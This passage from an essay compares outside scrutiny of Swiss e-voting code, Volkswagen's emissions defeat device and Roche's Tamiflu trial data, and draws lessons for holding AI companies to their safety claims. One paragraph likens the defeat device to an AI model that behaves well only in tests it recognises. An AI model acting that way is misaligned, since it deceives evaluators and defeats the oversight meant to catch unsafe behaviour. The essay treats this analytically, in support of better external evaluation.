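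The programme is now much more open. Swiss Post lets anyone download the code and specifications, and it publishes every finding it accepts. It pays for flaws in the code, the cryptographic protocol and the documentation, with up to €230,000 for a way to change votes undetected. In the latest hacking test, in July 2026, it received 85 reports and confirmed six, none of them critical (Dauner, 2026, *Hacker test passed*). This result is more reassuring than the one from 2019 because outsiders can also examine the code and be paid for flaws they find.

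Openness hasn't prevented every failure. Swissinfo (2026) reported that in March 2026, 2,048 electronic votes arrived safely in the canton of Basel-Stadt, but officials couldn't count them because all the keys to the electronic ballot box failed.

### Three diesel cars

The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, commissioned the tests that exposed Volkswagen. Researchers had found that diesel cars in Europe emitted far more nitrogen oxides on the road than the law allowed, and the council hoped to use cars sold in the United States to show European lawmakers that low emissions were feasible. It gave West Virginia University a contract worth about $69,000, according to *The VW Story and Its Impact on Future In-use Emissions Compliance* (Carder, Besch and colleagues, 2016).

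In the spring of 2013 the university's engineers put portable instruments in a Volkswagen Jetta, a Volkswagen Passat and a BMW and drove the cars through Californian cities, along highways and up a mountain. Thompson, Carder and colleagues (2014) reported in *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* that the Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit and the Passat 5 to 20 times. The BMW generally stayed at or below the limit, except on the mountain route, where it emitted about ten times the limit.

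The engineers also tested the two Volkswagens in a laboratory belonging to the California Air Resources Board (CARB), the state's air pollution regulator. Both passed, the Jetta with about half the permitted emissions and the Passat with a little over a third. The laboratory test included a cold start, which normally increases emissions, while the road tests used warm engines, so the road results should have been better, if anything. The engineers checked their portable instruments against the laboratory's equipment, so a faulty instrument was unlikely to explain the difference.

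Thompson and colleagues didn't accuse anyone of cheating. They hadn't seen the engine software, and warned that their conclusions applied only to the three cars they had tested. But they had shown that the laboratory test used for official approval was a very poor guide to how the two Volkswagens behaved on the road.

CARB and the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) then investigated. Volkswagen announced a voluntary recall in December 2014, but the regulators kept asking questions. According to the EPA's formal notice of violation, Volkswagen admitted the truth only once it was clear that the agencies wouldn't approve its 2016 diesel models without an adequate explanation. On September 3, 2015, its engineers told CARB that the cars contained a "defeat device", software that recognised the official test and fully controlled emissions only while the test was running.

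The software was in diesel cars from model years 2009 to 2015, which emitted up to 40 times the permitted pollution, according to the EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*. Regulators' routine checks had missed it for years. A week after accusing Volkswagen, the EPA announced that it would start screening cars for such devices.

Measuring exhaust was enough to refute the claim that the cars met the limit in normal driving, but it couldn't show why they failed. Finding that out required making Volkswagen explain its software, which a university couldn't do. AI evaluators have a similar problem when a model behaves well in tests it recognises, except that the model may have learned this behaviour without anyone intending it.

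### The Tamiflu trial reports

Tamiflu, a flu drug made by Roche, shortens the illness slightly. Governments stockpiled it for a pandemic largely because they believed it also prevented complications and kept people out of hospital. Britain spent £424 million on its stockpile, according to Parliament's Public Accounts Committee.

Much of the support for this belief came from *Impact of Oseltamivir Treatment on Influenza-Related Lower Respiratory Tract Complications and Hospitalizations* (Kaiser and colleagues, 2003), some of whose authors worked for Roche. The paper combined ten trials and reported that the drug reduced hospital admissions by 59%, but eight of the ten had never been published in full. The US Food and Drug Administration had seen the underlying data, and the drug's American label said that Tamiflu had not been shown to prevent bacterial complications.

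Cochrane, an international network that reviews medical evidence, had relied on the 2003 paper in an earlier review. In 2009 a Japanese paediatrician, Keiji Hayashi, pointed out that its reviewers hadn't seen most of the trials. The reviewers asked Roche for the data. Roche offered to share it if they signed a confidentiality agreement and kept the agreement's existence secret, but they refused. Roche later promised full reports but at first supplied only parts of them. The European Medicines Agency released some material in 2011, and Roche handed over the full reports, with some redactions, in 2013 after a long public campaign by the medical journal *The BMJ*.

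Jefferson, Jones and colleagues (2014) published the results in *Oseltamivir for influenza in adults and children*, which accompanied the new Cochrane review. Tamiflu shortened symptoms in adults by 16.8 hours, from 7 days to 6.3. It didn't significantly reduce hospital admissions, and it caused nausea and vomiting. It appeared to reduce pneumonia, but most trials hadn't confirmed the diagnosis with X-rays or laboratory tests, and the effect wasn't significant in trials that used a more detailed diagnostic form.

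Roche rejected the review's conclusions, defended its data and criticised the reviewers for leaving out observational studies, which follow patients in ordinary care. Such studies can include many more people with severe illness than the trials did, but patients who receive a drug may differ from those who don't in ways that distort the comparison.

Some later evidence supported Roche. *Oseltamivir treatment for influenza in adults* (Dobson et al., 2015) found that 0.6% of infected patients who took the drug went to hospital, compared with 1.7% of those who took a placebo. A foundation paid for this analysis with a grant from Roche. Much of the disagreement with the Cochrane reviewers was about which patients to count. Dobson and colleagues concentrated on patients with confirmed flu, while the Cochrane reviewers counted everyone in the trials, partly because they suspected that the drug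 affected the antibody tests used to confirm infection.

But *Evaluation of Oseltamivir Used to Prevent Hospitalization in Outpatients With Influenza* (Hanula and colleagues, 2023) also focused on confirmed cases. It combined 15 trials with 6,295 patients and found no significant reduction in hospital admissions, although it couldn't rule out a modest one. The Cochrane reviewers' doubts about hospital admissions have therefore held up fairly well, but the question isn't settled, especially for patients at high risk.

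The review probably contributed to a change in official advice. In 2017 the World Health Organization moved Tamiflu from the core section of its essential medicines list to a secondary section and limited the listing to severely ill hospital patients. American health officials continued to recommend it more widely.

### Delay and the power to compel

| | Swiss Post | Volkswagen | Tamiflu |
|---|---|---|---|
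| What was secret | The source code, until the law forced its release | The engine software | Most of the full trial reports |
| Who had the evidence | Registered researchers, and anyone who found an unofficial copy | Anyone with a car and portable instruments could measure the exhaust | Roche and regulators, and later the Cochrane reviewers |
| Terms of access | A 45-day publication delay, which the researchers avoided by not signing | None from Volkswagen | Roche first demanded secrecy, then released reports with some redactions |
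| Time to correction | About seven weeks from the code's release to the system's withdrawal | About 16 months from the university's report to the admission | More than four years from the request for data to the 2014 review |
| Who could compel it | The federal government, which authorises voting systems | The EPA and CARB, which approve cars for sale | Drug regulators could restrict its use, but the reviewers had no power over Roche |

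The two faster corrections came where an authority could keep the product off the market and had a fairly clear standard for doing so. Swiss law required a conclusive proof of an honest count, and American law limited these cars to about 0.04 grams of nitrogen oxides per kilometre. There was no equivalent number for deciding whether Tamiflu was useful enough to stockpile. Three cases can't show whether the authority or the standard mattered more, but a claim that an AI model poses "very low" risk is usually subject to neither. California's SB 53 doesn't require anyone to approve a model before release. The US government did interrupt access to Claude Fable 5 through export controls, but these don't set a published safety standard that an outsider could show a model has failed.

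Volkswagen couldn't stop people from driving its cars with instruments attached, and it didn't know which cars they would choose. People can test a released chatbot in a similar way, but the company runs it on its own computers, where it can watch the tests, change the model overnight or close the tester's account. Outsiders can't test an unreleased model without the company's permission, as Britain's AI Security Institute found with Mythos 5.1. An AI version of the road test can therefore refute a claim about a public product's safeguards, but not a claim about how a model behaves inside the company.

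AI companies could adopt only part of the Swiss approach. A well-designed voting system should stay secure when everyone can read its code, whereas publishing a model's weights would let anyone remove its safeguards. An AI company could still let someone else judge its bounty entries and set a fixed publication date that doesn't depend on its own replies.

Of the three cases, the Tamiflu dispute is the most like one over a risk report, because outsiders couldn't repeat the original observations and needed the company's documents. Even after outsiders had the documents, experts still disagreed about which patients to count. Access to an AI company's unredacted evidence may likewise narrow a disagreement without ending it.

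### The cases nobody hears about

These cases are famous because the outsiders succeeded, so we can't use them to estimate how often outsiders succeed. If outsiders challenged 100 false claims and overturned three, a history of famous cases might contain only those three. There would be little public record of the other 97, particularly if the challengers had signed non-disclosure agreements.

The delays in the table are probably too optimistic for the same reason. A false claim that takes 30 years to expose can't yet appear among cases from the past 20 years. Famous cases also tend to involve large errors. The engineers in West Virginia could hardly overlook emissions 35 times the limit, but if a car had exceeded the limit by 20%, they might have blamed hills or traffic.

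Before the American road tests, European Commission scientists used a similar method and found that diesel cars emitted on average four to seven times the permitted nitrogen oxides on certain routes, according to research cited by Thompson and colleagues. The European tests didn't expose Volkswagen's software. Anyone who studied only the American case could easily overestimate what a good measurement achieves by itself.

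A fairer study would choose the claims before knowing what happened to them. For AI, researchers could list every safety claim in the system cards that the main developers published in one year, then record who tried to test each claim, what access they had and whether anything changed. They would keep claims that nobody managed to test on the list.
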